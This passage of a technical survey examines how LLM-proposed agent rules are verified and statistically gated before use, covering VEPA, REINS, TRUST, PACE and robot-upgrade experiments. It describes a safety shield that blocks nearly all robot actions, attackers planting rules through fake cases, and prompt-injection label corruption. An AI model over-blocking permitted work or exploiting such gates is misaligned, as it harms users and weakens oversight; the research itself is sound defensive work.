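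The LLM could repair the permission rule by adding the condition "recipient in {internal}". The two rules would then have no recipient in common, and one empty row is enough to prove that they cannot conflict. The proof covers every event the record can describe, including combinations the agent has never encountered.

Passing the verifier's check does not show that the permission rule is right. If the LLM had added "recipient not in {external}" instead, that would also have removed the overlap, and the verifier would have accepted it. But VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, distinct from "external", so the rule would have allowed an email with confidential data whenever the parser could not identify the recipient. Nguyen and colleagues tell the LLM to exclude "unknown" explicitly in such conditions, but the verifier does not enforce this.

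Because a verified rule can still be too broad, VEPA keeps it out of the active set until enough evidence supports it.

### Why holding rules back cannot create a conflict

Keeping some rules in a verifier-approved set inactive does not require another conflict check, because every subset of a conflict-free set is also conflict-free. To prove this, let π be a conflict-free set and let A be any subset of it. Any two rules in A that give opposite decisions also belong to π, so their scopes do not overlap. Therefore, A is conflict-free. A is also well-formed, because that condition applies to each rule separately.

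Nguyen and colleagues apply this argument to the system's whole lifetime. VEPA starts with a conflict-free set and accepts an update only if the resulting set passes both checks. The active set is always a subset of an approved set, so it never contains a conflict. Promoting or demoting an approved rule therefore requires no new conflict check, and a single check of 20 rules covers all of the roughly one million possible active sets.

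VEPA's guarantee depends on checking candidate rules against each other as well as against the active ones. Otherwise, two candidates that are each consistent with the active rules but contradict each other could both be promoted. However, an incorrect candidate can block a correct one, even though the incorrect one has no influence on the agent's decisions. The LLM then has to delete or rewrite the incorrect candidate before the correct one can enter.

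Holding a rule back can still do harm in a system where specific rules override general ones. Suppose a shop has an active rule to refund cheap orders and an exception for gift cards that is waiting to be promoted. The active rules don't conflict, but the agent will refund gift cards until the exception is promoted. VEPA has no overriding rules, so the refund rule would have to exclude gift cards in its own condition. If no active rule covers an event, VEPA makes no decision, and a fallback such as an LLM judge may handle it. The proof does not cover the fallback's decisions.

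The proof does not cover mistakes the parser makes when it records events. If the parser records a confidential file as public, the refusal rule does not apply, and the file may leave the organisation even though the verifier and the rules worked as intended. Nguyen and colleagues therefore claim a guarantee only for a given record, not for the raw events behind it. The record also has a fixed list of fields, so if a new danger depends on a fact that has no field, no rule can use that fact until someone extends the record.

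### Testing a driving rule in simulation

The safety of a driving manoeuvre depends on what happens over the next few seconds, so comparing the conditions of two rules reveals little about it. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that simulates those seconds before it accepts a new rule. The planner chooses between five manoeuvres: changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, speeding up, slowing down, and continuing as before. It normally relies on stored rules, but if none fits the scene well, an LLM proposes a new one.

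The proposed rule combines a manoeuvre with conditions on quantities such as time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. REINS sets the numerical thresholds from recent driving data. A model that has learned from driving records then predicts the scene over the next H steps, assuming that the car carries out the manoeuvre. REINS accepts the rule r in the current scene s_t only if each of its conditions p holds at each predicted step:

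Accept(r, s_t) = ⋀_p ⋀_{h=1…H} p(ŝ_{t+h})

Here ŝ_{t+h} is the predicted scene after h steps, and ⋀ means that all the conditions must be true.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 25 metres behind another travelling at 15. The gap is closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. The LLM proposes the rule "if the time to collision is more than 3 seconds, continue as before". The condition is true now, but if neither car changes speed, the gap will be 15 metres after two seconds and the time to collision will be exactly 3 seconds, so the rule fails a two-second simulation. Slowing down by 2 metres per second each second would pass, because the time to collision would rise to 19 seconds.

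A rejected rule does not enter the memory. If the planner has found any stored rules for the scene, even weak matches, it takes the action they support most strongly. Otherwise it alerts a human to take over and meanwhile chooses the action that maximizes the smallest predicted time to collision. The car does not have to wait for the LLM, because the full process of proposing and testing a rule, which takes about 1.6 seconds, runs in the background while a fallback that takes 2.6 milliseconds controls the car.

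In 1,000 simulated highway episodes, the LLM made roughly 39,000 proposals. REINS rejected 2.1% for invalid form and 18% for failing the simulation. The remaining 31,000 or so included many duplicates and produced only 57 different new rules. An audit found 54 of these consistent with driving guidelines and the other three too specific, even though they had passed the simulation.

A faulty rule also stays in memory, because REINS never removes a rule it has accepted. But the planner simulates its leading options again each time it chooses an action, which gives it another chance to avoid a bad manoeuvre.

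The REINS test is much weaker than Gordon's. Her model checker examines every state that a plan can reach, whereas REINS accepts a rule after predicting one future from one scene. The rule may later apply in many other scenes. The LLM also chooses the rule's conditions, so if its proposal omits an important danger, REINS does not test the rule against that danger at this stage.

The result also depends on the model's accuracy. When Cui and colleagues replaced the learned model with one that assumed every vehicle would keep a constant velocity, the share of highway episodes with a collision rose from 5.67% to 8.47%. REINS also uses the model to choose actions, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from accepting worse rules.

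Cui and colleagues argue that errors in the learned model tend to make REINS reject actions rather than accept unsafe ones. That cannot be true of every error. If the model wrongly predicted that the car ahead was about to accelerate, the rule to continue as before could pass the test. Gordon's proofs have a similar weakness because they cover only the automaton. If the real lander can do something its automaton leaves out, the model checker will not examine it.

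## How much evidence a rule needs before use

A rule can pass a verifier and a simulator and still be wrong about real cases. So VEPA also counts how often each candidate rule has been right, and promotes a rule when its count is good enough.

### VEPA's evidence gate

Nguyen and colleagues treat a rule's error rate, q, as unknown, where q is the share of cases in its scope that the rule decides wrongly. They describe what is known about q with a Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α₀ and β₀. VEPA initially sets both to 1, which makes the curve flat, so every error rate is equally likely.

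Each labelled case in the rule's scope then counts for or against it. Suppose s cases support the rule and c contradict it. If the cases are independent and the error rate stays the same, Bayes' theorem gives this updated curve:

q | evidence ~ Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)

VEPA promotes the rule when a chosen quantile U of this curve is no higher than a limit τ:

U = Q₁₋δ[Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)] ≤ τ

Here Q₁₋δ is the value that q is below with probability 1 − δ. By default, τ is 0.05 and δ is 0.5, so U is the median and the gate opens when the error rate is at least as likely to be below 5% as above it.

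If the starting curve is flat and no case contradicts the rule, the probability that q is above 0.05 is 0.95^(s+1). The gate needs this to be at most one half:

0.95^(s+1) ≤ 0.5

Since 0.95¹³ is 0.513 and 0.95¹⁴ is 0.488, s + 1 must be at least 14, so 13 supporting cases are enough. Nguyen and colleagues put the requirement at about 32 after one contradiction and about 51 after two. Each contradiction adds 19 cases because a 5% error rate means 19 right decisions for every wrong one.

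A more cautious designer could use the 95% quantile, which requires a 95% probability that the error rate is below the limit. The condition becomes 0.95^(s+1) ≤ 0.05, which raises the number of cases required from 13 to 58.

| Contradicting cases | Supporting cases needed at the median | Supporting cases needed at the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 58 |
| 1 | 32 | 91 |
| 2 | 51 | 121 |

Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could become active with little feedback, and they say it is not a conservative bound. VEPA can also set different limits for the two decisions, so a shop could require more evidence for a rule that pays out money than for one that refuses payment.

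The refund rule started with three supporting cases. With only those cases, the median for its error rate is 16% and the 95% quantile is 53%, so the rule fails both versions of the gate.

### What 13 clean cases are worth

Suppose gift cards make up 15% of the shop's cheap refund requests, so the rule is wrong 15% of the time. The probability that its next 13 cases include no gift cards, and that the shop therefore promotes the rule, is 0.85¹³, or about 12%. If the gate required 58 clean cases, the probability would be 0.85⁵⁸, or about 1 in 12,000.

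The stricter gate also holds back good rules. A rule that is wrong only 1% of the time has a 44% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 58 cases, and the requirement then rises to 91 cases.

VEPA can correct a mistaken promotion. If a rule was promoted after 13 clean cases, its first contradiction raises the requirement to 32 cases and returns the rule to the candidate set. A rule that is wrong 15% of the time makes its first mistake after about seven cases on average, so the damage could be small. But the correction only happens if somebody notices the mistake and labels it, and the shop learns of a bad refund late.

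### Testing many candidates

An agent that keeps learning proposes many rules. If 100 candidates are each wrong 15% of the time, about 12 of them will be right on all of their first 13 cases. This is the multiple testing problem. A test that is rarely wrong about a single candidate will still make many errors over a long list.

The share of promoted rules that are bad depends on the quality of the proposals. If the agent also proposes 100 rules that are never wrong, about 12 of the 112 promoted rules will be bad, or 11%. If it proposes only ten such rules, the same gate will promote about 22 rules, and about 12 of them, or 55%, will be bad.

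One response is to limit the familywise error rate, the chance of even a single false promotion. To keep the total risk at 5% across 100 candidates, the designer can allow each one a risk of 0.05/100, or 0.0005. A rule with a 5% error rate produces n clean cases with probability 0.95ⁿ, so each rule needs 149 clean cases to bring that probability below 0.0005.

Another response is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of promoted rules that are bad. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. It ranks the m candidates from the strongest evidence to the weakest and finds the largest k for which the kth candidate satisfies

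p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k·r/m

Here p₍ₖ₎ is the probability that a rule at the limit would have produced a record at least as good as the kth candidate's, and r is the tolerated false discovery rate. The method promotes the first k candidates. If 50 of the 100 have equally long clean records and r is 5%, each needs a probability of at most 0.025, which takes 72 clean cases instead of 149. Weber and Taneja use this kind of control for each batch of candidate skills their system generates.

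Candidates in a running agent usually arrive one at a time, so the gate cannot rank them all first. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, adapt the idea to this setting. Their gate, TRUST, decides in each round whether to accept a change to an agent's prompts, memory or workflow. It limits the "false evolution rate":

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)]

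R is the number of accepted updates, and F is the number of false acceptances, meaning accepted updates that lower the agent's true score by at least a tolerated loss ε. TRUST starts with an error budget, 0.30 in the main experiments, and allocates part of it to each round. If 30 rounds get equal shares, the first update may have at most a 1% risk of false acceptance. After five acceptances, the permitted risk rises to 6%, because one more mistake would be a smaller share of all accepted updates. An LLM can shift some of the budget towards promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even if the LLM judges them wrongly.

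Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a greedy gate, which accepts any update that scores higher on the validation examples. On average across six combinations of model and benchmark, 45.59% of the updates the greedy gate accepted brought no true improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Of two gates that controlled the familywise error rate, one accepted only three updates in 30 runs of 30 rounds each, and the other accepted none.

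The greedy gate's average score gain was still only about 1.2 points below TRUST's, and it beat TRUST in two of the six settings. Its good updates made up for most of the bad ones. That may be acceptable when only the average score matters, but a customer harmed by a bad refund rule is not helped by a good rule applied to someone else.

### Checking after every case

VEPA checks its candidates again whenever new feedback arrives, which gives a bad rule more than one chance to pass. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time has a 25% chance of passing on its first 13 cases. If the gate checked after every case for as long as the rule existed, the rule's chance of ever passing would be about 33%, because it could make an early mistake and still reach 32 supporting cases. For the rule that is wrong 15% of the time, the chance rises only from 12% to 13%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their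 probability statement applies to a single check at a fixed time.

A sequential test allows any number of checks. One way to build one is to bet, case by case, against the claim that the rule is too unreliable. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and sets the odds so that wealth cannot grow on average if the claim is true. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore check after every case and promote the rule as soon as wealth reaches 20, and a rule that is too unreliable has at most a 5% chance of being promoted.

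For the refund rule and a 5% limit, the tester could multiply wealth by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.042) after each right decision and by 0.01/0.05 (0.2) after each wrong one. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, so the bet is fair. Wealth reaches 20 after 73 right decisions with no mistakes, and one mistake means 39 more right decisions are needed. A single check with the same 5% risk would need 59 right decisions with no mistakes, 14 fewer than when the tester can check after every case.

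ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies such a test to changes in an agent's instructions. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the test ignores problems that both get right or both get wrong. For the others, w is 1 if only the new version is right and 0 if only the old one is. Wealth E changes as follows:

E ← E·(1 + λ(2w − 1))

With the default λ of 0.5, a win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so eight straight wins are enough to reach 20. ZayxShawn tried this on small language models where no large improvement was available. On a set of school mathematics problems, a greedy gate made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes failed to improve the model. PACE made fewer than one change per run. These figures are averages over three runs per model.

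PACE limits the risk for each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could still produce up to five false promotions on average. ZayxShawn tried adding a correction across rounds, but it sometimes missed the one real improvement. But Gao and colleagues found that TRUST, which corrects across rounds, outscored PACE in all six settings.

Part of the explanation is that PACE requires evidence that an update is better, whereas TRUST in these experiments required only evidence that it did not lose ten points or more. This lower standard can let through more of the useful updates, but it can also let through a series of small losses. If the score measured refusals of harmful requests, TRUST's guarantee would allow an update that led the agent to carry out nine more harmful requests in every hundred.

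Betting can also monitor rules that are already in use. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, learn a set of warning rules from 180 recorded runs of a coding agent, freeze the set, and use it to decide when to stop new runs that seem likely to fail. A warning rule might fire when the agent repeats an action and the tool call fails. At each step, the method multiplies wealth by

exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(λ))

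where X is 1 if any rule fires and 0 otherwise, and p₀ is a reference level for how often the rules fire in successful runs. With the learned values, a step on which a rule fires multiplies wealth by about 1.07 and any other step multiplies it by about 0.77. The method stops a run when wealth reaches 100, which would take 73 consecutive steps with a warning.

In 120 new runs, *Learn then Bet* stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. That false alarm rate is 13.6%, compared with the 1% expected from a threshold of 100. The 1% covers only the betting, while the full bound also allows for successful runs in which the rules fire unusually often and for the chance that different training runs would have produced different rules. *Learn then Bet* does not decide whether to promote a rule, but a promotion gate would face the same problem if it took its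 reference level from the data that produced the rule.

### Statistical gates before language models

COMPOSER, which Gratch and DeJong built in the early 1990s, used a statistical gate for a planner's control rules. On each practice problem, it estimated how much time every candidate would have saved. After n problems, a candidate has an average saving X̄ and a variance S². COMPOSER reached a decision when n passed a set minimum and

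n·X̄² / S² > Q(α)²

Here Q(α) is the number of standard errors that a normally distributed average would exceed, in either direction, with probability α. COMPOSER discarded candidates with a negative average and adopted the best candidate with a positive one. To correct for multiple testing, it divided its total error allowance by the number of candidates.

Suppose a rule saves 2 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. At α = 0.05, it needs 97 problems if tested alone and about 229 if it is one of 20 candidates. The test uses a normal approximation, so its error rate is also approximate. It also measures only speed, so a rule could pass while making the planner fail on a few problems.

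Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh extended the approach to whole policies in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Their method splits past data into two parts, uses one to choose a new policy π, and keeps the other for a safety test. Because the old policy π_b produced the data, the test gives each past episode a weight:

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

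This is the product, over the steps of the episode, of how much more likely the new policy was to take each action aₜ in its situation sₜ. If staff waived the return for one in five similar orders and the new policy always would, each of those orders counts five times. The estimated performance ρ̂ is the average of the weighted results. One version of the test accepts the new policy only if

ρ̂ − t·σ̂/√n ≥ ρ_min

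where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the weighted results, t comes from Student's t distribution at the chosen confidence, and ρ_min is the lowest acceptable performance. If the old policy never took an action, the data hold no outcomes for it and no weight can supply them.

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues generalised this to any harm that a user can measure. They called the resulting methods Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, a character in Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

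Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm again chooses a candidate using one part of the data and tests it on the other. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of its best guess.

The number of cases such a test needs depends heavily on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which is common because it needs few assumptions, requires the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to stay within the limit. With a 5% limit, δ = 0.05 and no errors, that takes 600 cases, while an exact calculation for right-or-wrong decisions takes 59. The gate that accepted three updates in the experiment by Gao and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which partly explains why it accepted so few.

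### Cases that count for more than they should

These calculations assume that past cases are representative of future ones and correctly labeled. More cases make the estimate more precise but do not correct bias from unrepresentative cases or wrong labels.

The simplest bias comes from testing a rule on the cases that suggested it. VEPA scores a new rule against all the stored evidence, so a rule that an LLM writes to fit 13 past refunds can pass immediately. Editing a rule can have a similar effect. Suppose version 1 of the refund rule has 40 supporting cases and two contradictions, both involving gift cards. It needs 51 supporting cases, so it stays in the candidate set. Once the reviewer excludes gift cards, version 2 has 40 supporting cases and no contradictions, and it passes.

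The edit is right here because gift cards caused the failures. But if both failures had happened on a Tuesday, adding "not on a Tuesday" would have removed them from the rule's record just as well. Given enough fields, an LLM can nearly always find a condition that excludes the failures. Nguyen and colleagues suggest counting only held-out cases or cases that arrive after the rule was written, though this slows promotion.

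Held-out cases lose their value if the agent learns from the results and tries again. Weber and Taneja split their reference cases about three to one and hide the smaller part from everything that generates candidates. If a candidate passes the visible cases but fails the hidden ones, this suggests that the generator has been fitting its proposals to the visible cases. TRUST instead sets a higher standard for accepting an update when it reuses validation examples. In one setting, strengthening this correction reduced the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement from 23% to zero, but Gao and colleagues give no way to calculate the right strength from the data.

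Wrong labels can make good rules look unreliable and bad ones look safe. If staff mislabel 10% of cases at random, a perfect rule appears to be wrong 10% of the time and is unlikely to stay below a 5% limit. Systematic errors are more dangerous. A shop that counts closed tickets as successes would promote the refund rule after its first 13 cases every time. An attacker who can submit cases could likewise build a clean record for a planted rule.

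Whether a rule passes also depends on the mix of cases used to test it. Weber and Taneja tested a guard that decides whether to handle a request with a script or leave it to an LLM. It wrongly admitted 2.6% of ordinary paraphrases but 26% of requests near the edge of its scope. Under a 5% limit on wrong admissions, the guard would pass if tested mostly on ordinary paraphrases and fail if many of the test requests were near the edge.

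Old cases can outweigh new ones after conditions change. Suppose the refund rule has 200 supporting cases when the shop starts selling prepaid phone vouchers. VEPA's default gate would not demote the rule until the tenth wrong voucher refund, but it would demote a rule with 13 supporting cases after one. If the gate counted only the latest 60 cases, it would demote the refund rule at the third wrong refund, but the shop would also lose evidence about rare situations such as Christmas returns. *Closing the Feedback Loop*, a study of trading rules discussed below, weighs old and new evidence equally and acknowledges the same trade-off.

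### What shadow testing cannot record

Shadow testing avoids some of these biases because the cases are new and the rule did not affect which cases were selected. However, it does not show how customers' behaviour changes once the rule takes effect, which can raise the error rate sharply.

Suppose the refund rule, now without gift cards, agrees with the staff on 100 shadow cases in a row and passes even the strict gate. After promotion, it handles the usual four honest requests a day. Customers then discover that the shop refunds cheap orders without asking for the item back, and two people a day start to claim that an undamaged mug arrived broken. Two of every six refunds (33%) are now wrong. A thousand more shadow cases would not have revealed this, and reweighting past cases would not help either, because those customers were all dealing with the old procedure.

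Limited release gives some evidence, but it can understate how many false claims the rule will attract at full release. If the rule decides a random 10% of matching requests and staff catch false claims in the rest, a false $25 claim is worth $2.50 on average, compared with $25 at full release, so a trial at 10% may attract hardly any. The shop would learn more by raising the share in steps and starting a new count at each step.

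*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a sequential gate that corrects its test for the change an update causes and rejects the update when the result is inconclusive. The gate also widens its margin of error when the old version's results show a trend over time. Correcting for the change an update causes requires an estimate of how strongly people will respond, and the shop has no such estimate for a new refund rule until it acts on the rule.

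### Keeping the evidence after a rule is removed

If an operator deletes the record of a bad rule when removing it, the agent can propose the same rule again and test it as if it were new. A rule that is wrong 15% of the time has a 12% chance of passing a test that requires it to be right on all 13 of its first cases. If the agent forgets each failure and retests the rule on new cases, the rule has a 54% chance of passing at least once in six attempts. Designers also need records of failed rules to correct for multiple testing, because the correction depends on how many candidates the agent has tried.

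*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an append-only log for each rule, meaning it can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Each entry records an episode in which the system evaluated the rule, whether the rule helped, and under what conditions. The system stops giving a demoted rule to the agent but keeps the rule's log, so it has evidence for restoring it if the conditions in which the rule worked return.

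A single confidence score would not be enough to decide whether a rule is ready for use. If the score falls from 0.85 to 0.55, an operator needs a log of cases to see which ones caused the fall. The log also allows a recount after an edit, as VEPA does when a reviewer narrows a rule. Systems that overwrite a rule and keep only its score have to either discard the score or attach it to a rule it was not calculated for.

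Cui, Zhang and colleagues tested their system on forecasts of whether five large American shares would rise or fall. The agent learned from data for 2013 to 2016 and made its test forecasts for 2017. Without learned rules, it was right 51.2% of the time. Accumulating rules without evaluating them lowered this to 46.3%, while scoring and rewriting rules in place gave 51.1%. The full system, with logs, demotion and learned guidance on which rules to prefer, reached 56.5%.

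These versions differed in more than the logs, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping them. It also covers one test year in a mostly rising market. The stronger reason to keep the logs is that a gate cannot count past failures if the system has deleted the records of them.

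## Experiments that compare gated rules with immediate use

Researchers can calculate how often a gate should let a bad rule through, but to find out whether the gate improves the agent's performance, they have to run the same agent on the same cases with and without it. Many of the rules a gate holds back may be good, and the agent has to handle their cases some other way in the meantime. Nguyen and colleagues ran this comparison for VEPA, their rule-learning guardrail.

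### The VEPA experiments

The experiments used three benchmarks of recorded agent runs, with each run labelled safe or unsafe. ASSEBench-Safety has 1,476 cases and includes privacy violations, physical risks and misinformation. ASSEBench-Security has 817 cases and includes data theft and unauthorised access. ATBench has 1,000 cases about using tools, some of which are malicious or misleading. In each benchmark, refusing is the right decision in about half the cases.

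In each round, a guardrail decided a batch of cases it had not seen before. The researchers then revealed the right answers for half of the batch, and the guardrail updated itself before the next round. They repeated this with five random orderings of the cases.

Four other systems learned from the same answers. AGrail revises a written safety checklist. LiSA keeps written policy memories and reuses one only if its confidence in that memory is high enough, so it has its own gate. RIPPER and Hoeffding Tree are older methods that learn rules and decision trees, respectively, without an LLM to propose them. The researchers also tested an LLM that did not learn.

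They scored each system by F1, which combines two measures. For refusals, precision P is the share of the system's refusals that were right, and recall R is the share of unsafe cases that it refused:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Nguyen and colleagues calculated F1 for refusals and for permissions and averaged the two. A guardrail that refused every case in a balanced benchmark would score 0.67 for refusals and 0 for permissions, for an average of 0.33. If a system wrongly refuses as often as it wrongly permits on a balanced benchmark, its F1 equals the share of cases it decides correctly.

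The table gives the final results on a mixed stream of cases from all three benchmarks. The regression rate is the share of cases that a system got wrong after its updates, out of those that every system had decided correctly beforehand.

| System | What it learns | F1 | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEPA | Symbolic rules | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | Written policy memories | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | Rules, relearned each round | 0.79 | 12.7% |
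| AGrail | A written checklist | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree | A decision tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

VEPA made roughly six fewer mistakes per 100 decisions than LiSA. Four of VEPA's developers had also worked on LiSA, so they probably ran LiSA competently. But both systems have gates, so comparing them reveals little about the value of gating. AGrail is a better comparison for LiSA, because both write their lessons in plain language and only LiSA gates them. LiSA's F1 was slightly higher than AGrail's, and its regression rate was slightly worse. The two systems differ in other ways, but there is no sign here that a confidence gate on written memories prevents regressions.

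These scores cover only the cases for which VEPA had an active rule. The other systems decided the same cases, but this selection may have favoured VEPA because its rules become active where evidence is plentiful. By the last round, its active rules decided about 80% of new cases on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a version that sent the remaining cases to an LLM judge. This version had the best score on the whole stream, so the selection does not explain all of VEPA's lead.

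The size of the lead is less certain. It was 0.09 over the best alternative on ATBench but only 0.02 on ASSEBench-Safety. In a longer, 30-round test, VEPA scored 0.85 and LiSA 0.81, but each system's score had a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.07 across orderings.

### What removing the gate changed

The most direct evidence about gating comes from an ablation study by Nguyen and colleagues. Removing the evidence gate, so that every rule that passed the verifier took effect immediately, lowered the final F1 by 0.03. Removing the verifier, which checks that rules are valid and do not conflict, lowered F1 by 0.13.

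Most of the benefit therefore came from a check that does not require waiting for new cases. The exact ratio is doubtful because the version without a verifier used the LLM's changes directly, so it may also have lost VEPA's search through up to 30 candidate changes per update. In a separate ablation, a weaker form of that search lowered performance by 0.04.

The 0.03 may understate the gate's benefit in use. In the ablation, no LLM judge handled the cases without an active rule, and each counted as a mistake, which penalises a system for holding rules back. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, a gated system has active rules for 850 and decides 90% of them correctly, while the same system without a gate has active rules for 950 and decides 78% of them correctly. If abstentions count as mistakes, the gated system gets 765 cases right and the ungated one 741. If a judge that is right 70% of the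 time decides the remaining cases, the totals become 870 and 776, and the gate's advantage grows from 24 cases to 94.

The gate in this experiment may also have delayed new rules very little, because VEPA scores them on stored cases. The result does not show how a gate would perform if it counted only cases that arrived after the rule was learned.

The number of verified rules still grew faster than the number of active ones throughout the mixed stream, and by the end the active set was much smaller than the full set. Since the active rules decided over 80% of cases in most of the tests, many of the waiting rules probably duplicated active ones or covered rare situations, where 13 supporting cases can take a long time to accumulate.

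F1 also weights all mistakes of one kind equally, so stopping a rule that would have released a customer database counts the same as stopping one that would have released a lunch menu. The ablation therefore measures the gate's effect on routine accuracy but provides little evidence of its value in preventing rare, severe harm.

### Scarce and corrupted feedback

Few deployed agents learn the right answer for half of their cases. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the mixed-stream test with less feedback and obtained these F1 scores:

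| Cases with feedback | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

If the stream contained all 3,293 cases, feedback on 5% would give about 165 answers. With 13 supporting cases per rule, those answers could support only about 12 rules that share no cases. VEPA may therefore have decided far fewer cases than it did with full feedback, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report its coverage for this test.

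The same question arises with wrong feedback, which the researchers tested by reversing 10% of the answers at random. VEPA scored 0.81, AGrail 0.77 and LiSA 0.76. Random errors make even a perfect rule look unreliable, so many good rules probably stayed in the candidate set. A high score on the decisions VEPA made would not show this.

In another test, the researchers corrupted answers only for cases of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They corrupted 10% of the answers. VEPA scored 0.83, 0.05 above LiSA and 0.08 above AGrail. But the best alternative scored 0.81, and it must have been one of the systems without written memories, none of which has a candidate set. The test is therefore weak evidence that the gate itself protected VEPA. The score also combines all types of case, so it does not show how many prompt injections VEPA allowed.

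### Upgrading a simulated robot

VEPA's rules determine whether someone else's action may go ahead. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) instead tested a gate on the skills an agent uses to act. They simulated a robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects, and produced new versions of these modules over six rounds.

One robot kept its original modules. Another installed each new version immediately. The third put each version through compatibility checks, sandbox trials and shadow testing before installing it, and could roll it back later. The table shows final-round averages over 15 runs. An unsafe activation is an installed version that leads to unsafe behaviour.

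| Measure | Original modules | Immediate upgrades | Gated upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The gate prevented all the unsafe activations, but it also seems to have prevented most of the improvement. Immediate upgrades raised task success by 7.4 percentage points, and gated upgrades raised it by 1.9. Results varied so much between runs that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. Qin and colleagues estimate that it would take 25 to 30 runs to tell whether the gap is real, and they treat it as probably real.

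The 60% figure depends heavily on the mix of good and faulty versions in the test. Each type of module had six good versions and eight faulty ones, so 57% of the candidates were faulty. A robot that installs every candidate will install faulty versions at about that rate. A real development team would presumably produce a smaller share of faulty versions, which would make immediate upgrades look less dangerous.

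In a separate screening test, the compatibility checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The six faulty versions that passed had faults within the checks' tolerances, and later stages had to find them. Shadow testing found about 40% of the regressions that the sandbox and shadow stages detected. It found every case in which a new version retried its movements too often, a fault that appeared only with live timing.

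The gate may have been much stricter in other conditions. Qin and colleagues tested it with three sets of operating limits, and it stopped every faulty version in all of them. They also report a "false accepts" rate of 54% to 64%, but they say it rises because stricter limits reject more candidates. Since no unsafe version became active, the rate probably counts good versions that the gate rejected. If so, the gate blocked more than half of the useful upgrades.

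Rollback was less reliable than the gate. When the researchers disturbed the robot's sensors, its motors or the positions of objects after an upgrade, rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts. A designer who relied on rollback alone would have to accept that it fails about one time in five, along with any harm done before the rollback began.

### Blocking a bad version or reversing it later

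Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, compared a gate directly with rollback. Their simulated robot used two arms to put a peg into a hole. Its skill modules were neural networks that continued to train, so each candidate was a complete new version of a module. In each of four runs, the researchers added random noise to the weights of three candidates to damage them, for a total of 12 known regressions.

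With immediate use, a damaged version reduced the robot's reward by 14.5% on average. Further training repaired the damage after about one round in 11 of the 12 cases.

The gate tested the candidate and the current version in 30 new episodes each, and promoted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. It rejected all 12 damaged versions, which was almost certain in advance because the researchers had chosen a noise level that reduced the reward by 16% to 36%. Smaller losses could pass and accumulate, because the gate always compares a candidate with the version in service. Five successive losses of 9% would each pass, and together would leave the reward at 62% of its original level.

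The rollback system promoted every candidate and restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15% below its recent median. It reversed 9 of the 12 damaged versions and never reversed an undamaged one. All three misses came from the same run, in which the losses were between 6% and 13.4%. In a later test with milder damage, rollback never triggered at the four lowest noise levels.

The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, but the rate varied widely between runs. It was zero in two runs, 40% in another and 50% in the last. Some of the rejected candidates may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also cause regressions, so these rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

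### A gate that promotes nothing

Qin and colleagues also described a failure of their own safety shield that matters for anyone testing a gate. The shield blocked dangerous movements, and they scored it by how many violations it prevented. On five tasks it prevented 98% to 100% of them. But they had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace, and the shield replaced 75% to 100% of the robot's actions with no movement. With the shield on, the robot completed none of its six tasks. Without it, the robot succeeded on only one task, and only 2% of the time, so the blocked actions are stronger evidence of the problem than the failed tasks.

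A gate that promoted nothing would prevent every bad promotion in the same way. An experiment has to show what happened to the good rules as well, which is difficult if there are none. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, met this difficulty with OpenETA, a system in which an LLM controls a robot by choosing one tool at a time. The LLM can propose an update u to its written skills, and OpenETA promotes the update only if it passes four tests:

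Promote(u) = D(u) ∧ Q(u) ∧ R(u) ∧ H(u)

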